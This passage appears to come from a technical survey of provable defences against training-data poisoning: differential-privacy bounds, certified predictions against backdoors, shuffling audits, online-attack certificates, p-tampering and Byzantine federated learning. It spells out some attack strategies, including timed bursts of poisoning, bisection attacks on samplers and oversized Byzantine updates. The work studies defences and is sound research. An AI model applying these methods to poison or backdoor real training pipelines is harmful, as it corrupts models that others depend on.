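Drawing each batch at random and keeping it secret strengthens the privacy guarantee, an effect called amplification by subsampling. Suppose one training step has ε = 1, each example is drawn with probability *q* = 0.01, and ten examples are poisoned. Suppose also that δ = 0, which requires a different kind of noise from DP-SGD's. If the batch is secret, the amplified privacy parameter ε′ is about 0.017, and the expected value of the objective the attacker is minimizing can't fall below e^(−0.17), or about 84%, of its clean value. If the attacker knows which examples the learner has drawn, it can choose its ten from among them. Sampling then gives no protection, and the bound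 drops to e^(−10), or about 0.00005, of the clean value.

These figures compare two guarantees. The guaranteed minimum is nearly 20,000 times lower when the attacker knows the batch, but a real attack may not gain that much from knowing it.

Developers usually rely on amplification to add less noise. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021), in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, explain that a learner can scale down its noise in proportion to *q*, the fraction of the data in each batch, and keep the same guarantee for the step. At *q* = 0.01, it would add about a hundredth of the noise. If the batches then become known, the remaining noise is far too small to support the stated guarantee.

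The amplified limit still holds when the attacker can watch the model. The analysis of DP-SGD already assumes that the attacker sees every noisy update, and the privacy guarantees of the steps can be combined even when each step depends on the results of earlier ones. An attacker could therefore rewrite its examples between steps and still face the amplified limit, as long as it finishes before the learner draws the next batch. The online attacker of Zhang and colleagues alters data already on its way to the learner, so it knows that its poison will be used, and the amplified limit doesn't apply.

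### Certifying single predictions

The theorem of Ma and colleagues bounds an average cost, so it can't say whether a particular prediction is safe. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, used DP-SGD to certify individual predictions. As in bagging, the defender trains many models and lets them vote, but here the models differ in their random batches and noise. Again, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that such a model chooses the most likely label and the runner-up. With δ = 0, *r* changes to the data can lower *p*₁ by a factor of at most e^(*r*ε) and raise *p*₂ by at most the same factor, so the prediction holds if

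*r* < ln(*p*₁/*p*₂) / (2ε)

For *p*₁ = 0.9, *p*₂ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the certificate covers 14 changes. Liu and colleagues used a more precise measure of privacy, suited to normally distributed noise, and estimated the probabilities from 500 or 1,000 models.

On pictures of clothing, they reported correct, certified predictions for 52.2% of test images against 80 changes to the training data. The best of the earlier methods they tested, which included bagging and fixed partitions, reached 27.2%. The attacker in their analysis knows the dataset, the training method and the prediction rule, and has unlimited computing power. But, as with bagging, the guarantee fails if the attacker sees the random draws (here the batches and noise) before choosing the poison.

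*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) found an error in the proof by Liu and colleagues. The proof accounts for the higher chance that a batch contains at least one of *r* poisoned examples, but it treats every such batch as if it contained only one. If several land in the same batch, they can push the model several times as far. The repaired bound assumes the worst case, in which any batch with poison contains all *r* examples, so it divides the effective noise by *r*. The certified budgets that Liu and colleagues reported therefore lack a valid proof.

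They may still be roughly right. With batches of 128 drawn from 60,000 images, 80 poisoned images would appear in about 16% of batches, and each affected batch would contain 1.09 poisoned images on average. That is much closer to the one per batch that the original proof assumes than to the 80 that the repaired bound assumes.

The 2026 paper also derives a sharper certificate, which weights each possible number of poisoned examples in a batch by its probability and handles every split of the *r* changes into additions and removals separately. For DP-SGD with Poisson sampling, no certificate can be stronger if it uses only the privacy of the training process and the models' votes. In experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the paper's method certified more than that of Liu and colleagues. If the defender also adds noise to the test images, the method covers backdoor attackers who alter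 both the training data and the test image. The certificates weaken with more training epochs, and the defender still has to train many models with secret batches.

### The shuffling that developers use

Poisson sampling requires random access to the whole dataset at every step, and its batches vary in size, which slows down hardware built for fixed sizes. Many developers therefore shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches, as in ordinary training. Nobody has a tight privacy guarantee for this method, so developers often report the ε that Poisson sampling would have given.

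Annamalai, Balle and colleagues audited those figures in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026. An auditor runs a training procedure many times, sometimes with a target example and sometimes with a blank in its place. An attacker looks at the noisy updates and guesses which was used. If it guesses right more often than the reported ε permits, that ε is too low, and the attacker's error rates give a lower bound on the true value.

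The auditors took 101 combinations of settings from two papers on private image classifiers and language models. One of the papers discloses that it shuffled the data but calculated ε for Poisson sampling. In about two-thirds of these combinations, the audit found a substantially higher ε than the Poisson calculation gives. The table shows some of the largest gaps for each dataset.

| Dataset | Reported ε | Lowest ε consistent with the audit |
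|---|---|---|
| MNLI (logical relations between sentences) | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Persona-Chat (conversations) | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| Places-365 (photographs of scenes) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.24 | 6.39 |

Leaving δ aside, ε = 3 would mean that an attacker who controls one example can't reduce its expected cost below 5% of the clean value. At ε = 12.73, the limit is 0.0003%. A poisoning certificate based on the reported ε would therefore greatly overstate the protection that the training procedure can guarantee.

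The auditors got these figures by simulating the training steps with gradients chosen by the attacker, instead of retraining the published models. In real training runs, the result depended on the attacker's power. With one inserted gradient per batch, a small image classifier with a nominal ε of 1 had a measured ε of 3.46 at a batch size of 100. At a batch size of 1,000, the measured ε was 0.96, so the audit found no violation. When the attacker controlled only the target's gradient, which is the closest case to an outsider with a few poisoned examples, the measured ε stayed below the nominal one in every setting tested. The audit refutes the reported guarantees, but it doesn't show that shuffling makes ordinary poisoning easier.

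Careless shuffling increases the privacy loss. At a nominal ε of 0.1, the audit measured 0.09 when the learner shuffled all 10,000 examples, and 0.29 when it shuffled them only within blocks of 1,000. In another test, the measured ε rose to 1.00 when the learner formed the batches first and then shuffled whole batches. Annamalai and colleagues found 290 public code files that form batches before shuffling and about 10,800 that shuffle first, though the files were mostly for ordinary training without privacy.

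### Why a fixed batch size matters

van Dijk and Ertan (2026), in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, explain why proofs for random sampling don't carry over to shuffling. In a batch of fixed size *m*, the target takes the place of another example. Suppose every other example pushes the model by −1. A batch without the target then sums to −*m*, while in the target's batch the other examples sum to only −(*m* − 1). The other examples therefore help to reveal where the target is. When the learner places every example independently, their positions carry no such information.

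van Dijk and Ertan instead analyse random allocation, also called balls-and-bins sampling. The learner assigns each example independently to one of the epoch's *M* batches, so it uses every example once, as in shuffling, but the batch sizes vary. The result is a closed formula for how much privacy one epoch gives. It doesn't cover shuffling itself. With two batches and σ = 1, they calculate exactly that the outputs for some pairs of shuffled datasets are easier to tell apart than their analysis would permit.

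The formula also limits the effect of poisoning. With σ = 1 and about 1.14 million batches, adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome, such as a working backdoor, by at most one percentage point. Numerical calculations put the true maximum at about 0.05 points. If the attacker knew which batch its example would enter, the limit would be 38 points. For ten added examples, the limit is 10 points if the attacker doesn't know which batches they will enter, but it would be almost 100 points if the attacker could put all ten in one known batch.

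With this guarantee, the learner needs about 11.4 million examples to keep the noise in each step tolerable. For 100 epochs, the same method of proof would require more than 100 billion. Van Dijk and Ertan expect that a better proof could reduce this to about a billion, because the privacy loss probably grows with the square root of the number of epochs.

Adding less noise doesn't solve the problem. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) proves a lower bound on the worst-case leakage of shuffled DP-SGD that rules out meaningful privacy when σ is below 1/√(2 ln *M*), or about 0.19 for 1.14 million batches. Annamalai and colleagues recommend that developers who want to keep the benefit of hidden batches replace shuffling with a scheme such as balls-and-bins sampling.

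### Correlated noise instead of secret batches

In federated learning, the server often can't sample participants at random, because it doesn't control which devices are available. Kairouz and colleagues therefore designed DP-FTRL, a differentially private version of the "follow the regularized leader" algorithm, whose privacy guarantee doesn't depend on keeping the batches secret.

The model after *t* steps depends on the sum of the first *t* gradients. DP-SGD adds fresh noise to each gradient, so noise accumulates in the sum. DP-FTRL instead adds noise to the sums of blocks of one, two, four steps and so on, arranged in a binary tree. To get the sum of the first seven gradients, it adds up the noisy totals for steps 1–4, 5–6 and 7. Successive sums share blocks, so their noise is correlated.

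Suppose training takes 1,024 steps and uses each example once. Each gradient then enters 11 blocks, so matching the privacy of DP-SGD without amplification requires adding √11 (about 3.3) times the noise of one DP-SGD step to each block. A running sum combines at most ten blocks, so the standard deviation of its noise is at most √110 (about 10.5) times that of one DP-SGD step, compared with up to 32 times for DP-SGD.

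The calculation doesn't depend on which examples enter which batch. The privacy guarantee holds for any order, including one chosen by an adversary, so knowing the order doesn't change the factor e^(−*k*ε). (As with other normally distributed noise, δ is positive, so the exact bound is the weaker one.)

On four standard datasets, Kairouz and colleagues found that DP-FTRL was more accurate than amplified DP-SGD at moderate to large ε, but less accurate at small ε, where the privacy requirement is strict. With a modest increase in computation, DP-FTRL could match amplified DP-SGD. It was always much more accurate than DP-SGD without amplification.

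Repeated epochs increase the privacy loss, because each example enters more blocks and can enter the same block more than once. The first published version of the paper did not account for this in one variant of the method. After the correction, the ε at which DP-FTRL overtakes DP-SGD rose for long runs and stayed the same for short ones.

The proofs also hold when the data is chosen adaptively. Kairouz and colleagues credit Smith and Thakurta with showing that the tree method stays private even when each item in the stream depends on earlier outputs. Training requires this property anyway, because each gradient depends on the current model.

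The privacy result of Kairouz and colleagues also suggests a guarantee against an online attacker who watches the noisy models and alters up to *k* examples as they arrive. One can compare the attacked run with a run in which the attacker stops one alteration earlier, and repeat until no alterations remain, much as Ma and colleagues do for a fixed dataset. This guarantee is an inference, since Kairouz and colleagues state no such poisoning theorem, and it requires the seed for the noise to stay secret.

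## Certificates against an attacker who adapts during training

Differential privacy limits an online attacker only as a side effect. Bose and colleagues set out to bound the damage such an attacker can do directly. Their learner receives one example at a time and applies a fixed update rule:

θ(*t*+1) = *F*(θ(*t*), *z*(*t*))

As before, each example *z*(*t*) comes from the attacker with probability ε. The attacker sees the whole history before choosing its example from a permitted set, such as all vectors up to a certain length. It tries to maximize the long-run average of a measure of harm, ℓ(θ). Bose and colleagues use this Markov decision process to limit the harm any permitted attack can do, whereas Zhang and colleagues used a similar one to plan effective attacks.

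### Long-run harm as a linear programme

Suppose we record the fraction of a long run spent at each combination of parameters θ and poison *z*. The average harm is the sum of ℓ(θ) weighted by these fractions, so it is linear in them. The fractions can't be negative, they add up to 1, and the run has to arrive at each value of θ as often as it leaves. These conditions are also linear, so finding the worst attack is a linear programme with infinitely many unknowns.

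Every linear programme has a dual, which puts a price on each constraint. Here the balance conditions get a price λ(θ) for each value of θ. By weak duality, any set of prices gives an upper bound on the original problem. This is the main theorem of Bose and colleagues: for any function λ, the long-run average harm is at most

*c* = max over θ and *z* of { E[λ(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ) }

where θ′ is the next value of the parameters, and E averages over whether the poison arrives and over the clean data.

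One can check this without any linear programming. By the definition of *c*, every step satisfies ℓ(θ(*t*)) ≤ *c* + λ(θ(*t*)) − E[λ(θ(*t*+1))]. Add up these inequalities over *T* steps, and all the λ terms cancel except the first and the last:

average expected harm ≤ *c* + (λ(θ(1)) − E[λ(θ(*T*+1))]) / *T*

If λ is bounded, the last term vanishes as *T* grows. The attacker must not be able to predict the random draws of clean examples or of the steps it will control. Barrier certificates rest on a similar argument and also require unpredictable draws.

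The theorem bounds an average over time, so it allows occasional severe failures. If the harm is the error rate and *c* is 5%, the model could still fail completely at one step in twenty. The accumulative attack of Pang and colleagues, which keeps a model accurate until a single batch ruins it, does little harm by this measure unless the defender chooses an ℓ that detects the preparation.

### The bound for a moving average

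Take the moving-average learner again, with a learning rate of 0.1 and ε = 0.1. Every clean number is 0, the attacker can submit anything from −1 to 1, and the harm is the squared error θ². With λ(θ) = *a*θ², the expression to maximise is

(1 − 0.19*a*)θ² + 0.018*a*θ*z* + 0.001*az*²

The best choice is *a* ≈ 8.14. The maximum is then 0.0180, at *z* = 1 and θ ≈ 0.134, so no adaptive attacker can push the average squared error above this value. Other choices give valid but weaker bounds. For example, *a* = 20 gives 0.032, and λ = 0 gives the trivial bound of 1.

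The best fixed poison is to submit 1 every time. The estimate then has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.0047, so the mean squared error is 0.0147. Adapting doesn't help the attacker here, because any poison other than 1 could only bring the estimate closer to zero. The certificate is therefore 22% too high because of the quadratic λ. Using λ(θ) = 5.26θ² + 0.947|θ| gives a certificate of exactly 0.0147.

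Adapting helps the attacker when the clean data are noisy. If the clean numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, for example, the estimate drifts above and below zero even without an attack, and an attacker who watches it can push it further in whichever direction it has already gone.

| Clean numbers | No attack | Best fixed poison | Poison that follows the estimate | Quadratic certificate |
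|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0.0147 | 0.0147 | 0.0180 |
| Normal | 0.0526 | 0.0621 | about 0.074 | 0.0793 |

With noisy data, following the estimate roughly doubles the harm the attacker adds, and the certificate is less than 10% above what this attacker achieves. An attacker who knew all the future clean numbers and which steps it would control could slightly exceed the certificate, reaching about 0.082 by a rough calculation. So this certificate holds against online attackers but not against order-aware ones, unlike a certificate computed for a known training order.

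### Tuning a learner with its certificate

Bose and colleagues use the certificate to choose a learner's settings as well as to judge it. They look for settings that minimise

clean loss + κ × certificate

averaged over several related datasets, where κ sets the weight on robustness. The learner then uses these settings on a new dataset whose distribution nobody knows in advance.

In the moving-average example with noisy data, this method would favour a lower learning rate. Cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the certificate from 0.079 to 0.019, because the estimate fluctuates less. The certificate can't go below 0.01, because the poison can shift the average estimate by up to 0.1 whatever the learning rate. A lower rate also means the learner takes longer to reach its long-run state.

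For mean estimation, the paper instead tunes random noise that the learner adds to each update. The researchers chose the noise using ten random 20-dimensional distributions and tested it on 50 others. They reported that the error under attack was much lower with the noise than without it.

The theorem can't explain this gain. Adding noise raises both the certificate and the clean error, so the tuning rule should choose no noise. In the example, noise as large as the noise in the data raises the certificate from 0.079 to 0.141. Noise can't help against the best attacker either, because that attacker could follow its plan for the noiseless learner and the noise would add its own variance to the error. Perhaps the simulated attack was worse at exploiting the noisy learner.

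The argument for regularisation is stronger. The classification experiments trained a linear classifier with a penalty of strength σ on large weights. If every input has a length of at most 1, this penalty keeps the length of the weight vector below 1/σ, so the hinge loss, which grows as the classifier becomes more confidently wrong, cannot exceed 1 + 1/σ. As σ rises from 0.003 to 0.06, the range used in the experiments, this ceiling falls from 334 to about 18. The certificate uses the update rule to give a tighter bound, but Bose and colleagues had to loosen the problem to make it solvable, for instance by letting yes-or-no variables take values in between.

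They tested this on pairs of classes from three image datasets, with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned. A pretrained network, which the guarantee doesn't cover, had already reduced each image to 30 features. They chose the learning rate and σ for classifying the digits 1 and 7, for example, using other pairs of digits. Three kinds of simulated attack always did less harm than the certificate allowed. The paper shows the gaps only in graphs, and the attacks may not have been the strongest possible, so a stronger attack could close part of each gap. In similar experiments on predicting how helpful or correct people would rate a chatbot's answers, settings with poor certificates also did badly under attack.

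All these certificates describe long-run behavior, which can take many steps to reach. The influence of old examples on the classifier fades over roughly 1/(learning rate × σ) steps, which ranges from about 3,300 to 6.7 million across the settings tested.

### If the attacker could save its budget

The main limit of this model is its assumption that the timing of attacks is random. A user who rates a chatbot's answers can often choose when to act, for example by staying quiet for weeks and then submitting many ratings at once.

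In the moving-average example with clean zeros, an attacker who still controls 10% of the steps but chooses which ones could poison 1,000 in a row and leave the next 9,000 clean. The estimate would stay near 1 for a tenth of the time, and the average squared error would be 0.099, more than five times the certified limit. An attacker who cares only about the final estimate would gain even more by poisoning only the last steps.

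Bose and colleagues don't cover this attacker, but their linear programme can be extended to do so. The extension adds a constraint that the attacker poisons at most a share ε of the steps, which gives the dual a multiplier that applies to each poisoned step. In the example, a multiplier of 1 and λ(θ) = 10|θ| prove that the average squared error is at most 0.1, which the long bursts almost reach. This bound is nearly seven times the true worst case for random timing.

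### What random timing always allows

A certificate gives an upper bound on the harm an attacker can cause. Theorems on *p*-tampering give a lower bound on the harm that an attacker with random timing can cause to any learner. In *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2017), the attacker gets the chance to replace each arriving example with independent probability *p*. It knows the past examples but not the future ones, and it may use only genuine examples with correct labels.

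Let *f* be the harm that results from a training sequence, on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the chance that the trained model gets a chosen test case wrong. Let μ and ν be the mean and variance of *f* over clean training sequences. If the clean examples are independent draws from one distribution, the attacker can raise the average harm to at least

μ + *p*ν / (1 − *p* + *p*μ)

minus an error that it can make as small as it likes. When its turn comes, the attacker draws a genuine example and estimates the average harm if training continued from there with clean data. The greater the harm, the more likely the attacker is to use the example. Otherwise it draws another.

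The attacker must be able to sample clean data and run the learner. The attack runs in polynomial time, but with the paper's method, a single estimate accurate to 0.01 takes about 530,000 simulated training runs. The theorem shows that no learner can rule out this attack in principle, but nobody could carry it out this way against a large model.

If the learner is deterministic and its answer on the test case is either right or wrong, ν equals μ(1 − μ). An error rate of 5% then rises to at least 5.5% when *p* is 10%. A learner with hidden randomness can have a much smaller ν. If it errs 5% of the time on every dataset because of its own secret shuffling, ν is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any increase in error.

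Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018), in *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, strengthened the result. For outcomes that are simply good or bad, the attacker can raise the probability of the bad one from μ to at least μ^(1−*p*), or from 5% to 6.7% in the same case. The attacker's turns no longer have to be independent, as long as it gets each one with probability *p*, and later examples may depend on earlier ones. The theorem therefore covers someone who controls ten randomly chosen participants out of a hundred. (The paper's separate theorem about participants states a larger effect, but it can't be right as written, because it would apply even to a learner that ignores its data and is always correct.)

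A small example shows that this limit can't be raised in general. Suppose a learner gets a test case wrong unless at least one of its 300 training examples is of a rare kind that makes up 1% of the data. With clean data, it gets the test case wrong 4.9% of the time. An attacker who controls each step with 10% probability can do no better than replace every rare example that arrives on the steps it controls, which raises the error rate only to 6.6%.

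### What choosing the moment adds

If the attacker here can see each training example before deciding whether to replace it, it replaces only the rare ones. That takes three replacements on average, instead of the 30 turns it gets with random timing, and the learner always gets the test case wrong.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, proved that something similar holds for any deterministic learner. Their attacker also works online with correctly labelled examples, but it decides which ones to replace. It replaces an example when a substitute would sharply raise the predicted chance of failure, or when the arriving example would lower it. To raise the probability of a bad outcome from μ to ρ with *m* examples, it needs at most

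(2/μ) × √(*m* ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

replacements on average. Raising a 5% failure rate to 99% takes about 92,000 replacements in a stream of a million examples, or 9.2%. In a stream of 100 million, it takes 0.92%. With random timing, control of 9.2% of the steps guarantees the attacker only an increase from 5% to 6.6%. The formula says nothing about short streams, since for these figures it exceeds the length of any stream under about 8,500 examples.

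The attacker's advantage depends on seeing each example before deciding whether to corrupt it. Mahloujifar and colleagues compared this attacker with one who must decide before each example arrives, with both limited to corrupting a share *p* of the examples. They assumed that some rule available to the learner fits the clean data perfectly, and that the learner chooses a rule consistent with everything it has seen.

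An attacker who must decide whether to replace an example before seeing it can do little to reduce overall accuracy. The examples it leaves alone are still a fair sample, and its replacements are correctly labeled, so they can't rule out the true answer. With *p* = 10%, the usual guarantee for 900 clean examples still holds for 1,000 examples under attack. A nearly identical guarantee holds when the attacks are timed at random.

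An attacker who sees each example before the learner does can stop the learner from getting everything right. Suppose there are 20 equally common kinds of input and the attacker can replace 10% of the examples. The attacker replaces every example of the twentieth kind, about 5% of the stream, with one of the nineteenth. The learner then has to guess the label for the twentieth kind. If the two possible labels are equally likely, the expected error is 2.5%, however much data the learner collects.

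### Participants who send arbitrary updates

In federated learning, a dishonest participant may send the server an update that no data could have produced. Researchers call this a Byzantine failure. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) compares Byzantine participants, who see all communication and can react to it, with participants who corrupt their own data before training and then follow the training protocol.

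In their analysis, the server averages the *n* − *f* updates that agree best with one another, where *n* is the number of participants and *f* is the number who misbehave. They measure stability, which is how much the loss on any example can change if one honest training example changes. An unstable learner may do much worse on new data than on its training data. For smooth convex losses, misbehaviour adds a term to this measure, and the term grows at the rates in the table. These rates omit constant factors, which may differ between the two columns.

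| Misbehaving participants out of 100 | Poisoned data: *f*/(*n* − *f*) | Byzantine: √(*f*/(*n* − 2*f*)) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| 49 | 0.96 | 4.9 |

The rate for poisoned data is known up to a constant factor. For Byzantine participants, Boudou and colleagues proved a matching lower bound only when at least a third of the participants misbehave. Below a third, they have an upper bound of order √(*f*/(*n* − *f*)), and it remains open whether Byzantine participants are worse than poisoned data by more than a constant factor. In their simulations with 15 participants, a Byzantine attack did more harm than the worst data poisoning for every number of dishonest participants they tried, from one to seven.

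The proof of the lower bound shows how the gap arises. Suppose 40 of 100 participants are Byzantine, and real gradients lie between −*C* and *C*. Of the 60 honest participants, 30 send *C* and 30 send −*C*, so their true average is zero. The Byzantine participants all send 2.06*C*. These 40 updates and 20 of the honest ones at *C* are closer together than the 60 honest updates are, so the server averages them and gets 1.71*C*. Poisoned data could never produce an average above *C*.

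The Byzantine participants also watch for a change in a single honest example. When they see one, they switch to sending enormous values, which the server discards, and the model follows the honest data instead. Changing one example therefore completely changes the course of training. Participants who committed to their data beforehand can't react this way.

These participants adapt and send oversized updates, which data poisoners can't do, and the size of the updates seems to matter more. Suppose dishonest participants could rewrite their data at every step but had to send true gradients, no longer than *C*. If two training runs differ in one honest example, all but at most 2*f* of the updates the server averages in each run come from honest participants whose updates are averaged in both. For convex losses, these shared honest updates never push the two models apart. Apart from the small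 effect of the changed example, the other updates can separate the models by at most 4η*Cf*/(*n* − *f*) per step, where η is the learning rate. That is only twice the bound for data fixed in advance. Boudou and colleagues don't state this result, but it follows from their method. It uses only the length limit for the dishonest updates, so it would also hold against Byzantine participants if the server shortened every update to at most *C*.

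Boudou and colleagues suggest a cryptographic remedy. Each participant would commit to a dataset before training and then prove, without revealing the data, that every update came from it. This would limit a Byzantine participant to poisoning its data before training, but the server would still need a robust way to combine updates computed from poisoned data.

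## What learning theory proves about visible and hidden randomness

Many of the guarantees in earlier sections fail once the attacker sees the learner's random draws. Theorists have measured how much this helps the attacker, mostly in problems much simpler than training a network, the simplest of which is drawing a fair sample.

### Sampling from a stream that the attacker writes

Suppose a learner keeps each item in a long stream with probability *p* to get a representative sample. For a given family of sets and error ε, the sample is representative if, for every set in the family, the share of the sample in that set is within ε of the share of the stream in it. For a stream of numbers, a natural family is all the sets of the form "at most *b*". A sample that is representative for this family has roughly the same percentiles as the stream.

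If the attacker has to write the whole stream in advance, a sample size of order

(*d* + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

is enough, however long the stream. Here δ is the permitted chance of failure and *d* is the family's VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, a measure of its complexity.

In *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019) consider an attacker who writes the stream one item at a time and sees whether the learner kept each item before writing the next. The attacker starts with the range from 0 to 1 and submits the midpoint, 0.5. If the learner keeps it, the attacker moves to the upper half of the range, and otherwise to the lower half. The attacker then submits the midpoint of the new range and repeats the process. Every new item is larger than everything the learner has kept and smaller than everything it has discarded, so the final sample consists of exactly the smallest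 items in the stream.

With 1,000 items and *p* = 0.1, the sample median would be about the 50th smallest item, at the 5th percentile of the stream. If the attacker had written the stream in advance, the sample median would typically be within about five percentile points of the stream's true median.

### Two ways to measure a family of sets

The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can split in every possible way, meaning that for each way of marking the points "in" or "out", some set in the family contains exactly the points marked "in". The sets "at most *b*" have dimension 1, because a single point can be in or out, but no such set contains the larger of two points without the smaller.

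The Littlestone dimension comes from a similar game in which the first player can choose each point after seeing the earlier marks. In each round, the first player names a point and the second player marks it "in" or "out". The dimension is the largest number of rounds for which the first player can ensure that every possible sequence of marks fits some set in the family. For the sets "at most *b*", the first player can start with 0.5. If the mark is "in", *b* is at least 0.5, and the next point can be 0.75. If the mark is "out", *b* is below 0.5, and the next point can be 0.25. On the real line, the first player can keep halving the range forever, so the dimension is infinite. If *b* can take only 2^64 values, the dimension is 64.

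The bisection attack is this game, with the learner's random draws supplying the marks. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) proved in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* that a fixed sample size works for streams of every length if and only if the family's Littlestone dimension is finite. When it is finite, the sample size needed is at most of the order given above, with the Littlestone dimension in place of *d*.

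For some families of sets, the attacker gains little from seeing the draws. To find the most common items in a stream, for example, the learner needs a representative sample only for sets that contain a single value. Both dimensions of that family are 1, because knowing one value in a set is enough to identify the set. Seeing the draws therefore raises the required sample size by at most a constant factor.

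### What the bisection attack costs the attacker

The attack needs extremely precise numbers. Halving the range 1,000 times takes about 1,000 binary digits, while a standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev also give a version that splits the range unevenly, so that the range shrinks less when an item is discarded, which is the more likely outcome. At *p* = 0.1, this version needs about 470 digits on average, which is still far too many for ordinary data.

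They also proved a guarantee for families with a finite number *N* of sets. The learner uses reservoir sampling, which keeps a sample of fixed size and randomly replaces old items with new ones. It needs a sample of at most

2 × (ln *N* + ln(2/δ)) / ε²

For a stream of 64-bit integers, about 9,900 items are enough to estimate every percentile to within ten points with 99% probability, whatever the attacker does and however long the stream is. If the learner needs accuracy on only one set, chosen in advance, the ln *N* term disappears and about 1,060 items are enough.

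The proof shows why a single set is safe. Suppose again that the learner keeps each item with probability 0.1, and let the sample's score be ten times the number of kept items in the set, minus the number of submitted items in the set. When the attacker submits an item from the set, the score rises by 9 with probability 10% and falls by 1 with probability 90%, so its average change is zero. Other items don't change the score. The attacker therefore can't push the score up or down on average, whatever it has seen so far. It gains only by waiting to see the draws before choosing which set to distort, so the number of sets matters.

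This argument fails if the attacker knows the draws in advance. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) classifies the sampling game as a white-box model because the attacker sees everything the sampler has stored. The attacker still doesn't see the next draw. An attacker who had the random seed could submit items from the set only when the learner was about to keep one. Items from the set would then make up the whole sample but only 10% of the stream. To bring the error below ε against this attacker, the learner would have to keep more than a fraction 1 − ε of the stream.

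### Attackers who have read the dataset

*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) examines how much seeing the clean data helps an offline attacker. Let ρ be the share of examples that the attacker may change. An *oblivious* attacker knows only the distribution that produces the data. It changes that distribution by at most ρ, and the learner draws its examples from the result. An *adaptive* attacker sees the actual examples before choosing which to change. Neither watches the training run, so "adaptive" means something different here than it does for an online attacker.

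An attacker can gain a lot from reading the data if the algorithm is badly designed. Blanc and colleagues describe a program that counts the heads in a series of fair coin tosses and outputs 1 if the number is a multiple of 100. With 10,000 tosses, it outputs 1 about 1% of the time, and an attacker who can only bias the coin by a percentage point barely changes that rate. An attacker who has seen the tosses can reach a multiple of 100 by changing at most 50 of them.

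The remedy is to collect more data and run the same program on a random sample of it. Suppose the learner collects a million tosses, the attacker changes 1% of them, and the learner then picks 10,000 at random. The attacker can set the total number of heads exactly, but the number in the sample still varies by about 50 either way, so the program again outputs 1 about 1% of the time.

Blanc and colleagues conjectured that this works for every algorithm. They proved it for attackers who only add examples. They also showed that algorithms which use the data only to estimate averages don't need the remedy at all. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved the general case. Take any algorithm that uses *n* examples, and run it on a random *n* out of *m*, where *m* is of order

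*n*⁴ (ln *c*)² / ε⁴

and *c* is the number of options the attacker has for each example, including leaving it alone. Then, for any outcome of training, the highest probability that an adaptive attacker can give it is within ε of the highest that an oblivious attacker could give it against the original algorithm.

If the attacker can only delete examples, or only flip binary labels, *c* is 2. If the attacker can replace an example with anything, ln *c* is proportional to the number of bits needed to write down an example.

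### Why a random part is enough

The hard part of the proof is showing that an oblivious attacker can imitate an adaptive one. A single oblivious attack can't always do this. Suppose the data are fair coin tosses and the attacker may change half of them. After seeing the tosses, an adaptive attacker can make them all heads or all tails, whichever takes fewer changes. Any two tosses drawn from the result match, and they are equally likely to be heads or tails. No single biased coin produces this pattern, but choosing at random between a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin does. The better of those two attacks does at least as well as the random choice between them, so some single oblivious attack does at least as well as the adaptive one.

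Blanc and Valiant show that such a mixture always exists, up to a small error. They imagine revealing *k* randomly chosen examples from the corrupted dataset. Any pattern the attacker imposed on the whole dataset mostly shows up in these *k*. Given these *k*, *n* of the remaining examples, chosen at random, behave almost like independent draws, with an error of about *n*√(ln *c*/*k*). But revealing more examples splits the attack into more cases, and some of these may be corruptions that an oblivious attacker is not allowed to make. This adds an error of about *n*√(*k* ln *c*/*m*). Setting both errors to ε gives *k* = *n*² ln *c*/ε² and then the formula for *m*.

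The two attackers are equivalent in theory, but the formula can give impractically large sample sizes. For *n* = 1,000, *c* = 2 and ε = 0.1, it gives about five quadrillion examples, before any constant factor.

For some problems, a learner needs many more examples when the attacker can see the data. Suppose a learner wants to estimate how many kinds of item exist, all equally common. Among 5,000 draws, a million kinds would produce about 12 matching pairs and 250,000 kinds about 50. An adaptive attacker, who has seen the draws, can hide the difference by deleting one item from each pair, at most 1% of the data. An oblivious attacker, who hasn't seen them, doesn't know which items will match. Blanc and Valiant prove that, for a problem of this sort, the number of examples needed against the adaptive attacker is roughly the square of the number needed against the oblivious one.

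In all of these results, the attacker sees the data but not which part the learner will use. Publishing the dataset therefore increases the sample size the learner needs by a polynomial factor, whereas leaking the seed can remove the guarantee entirely, as with bagging.

Blanc and Valiant extend the result to attackers with random timing, like those in the *p*-tampering theorems. Their extension requires the learner to collect all the examples before it draws its random part, so it doesn't cover Bose and colleagues' learner, which uses each example as it arrives.

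### Poison aimed at one prediction

In instance-targeted poisoning, the attacker sees the training set and the test case it wants the model to get wrong. It changes some of the training examples and succeeds if the model's answer on that test case is wrong. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, distinguish attackers who know the learner's random seed from weaker ones who don't, because the learner trains with fresh randomness.

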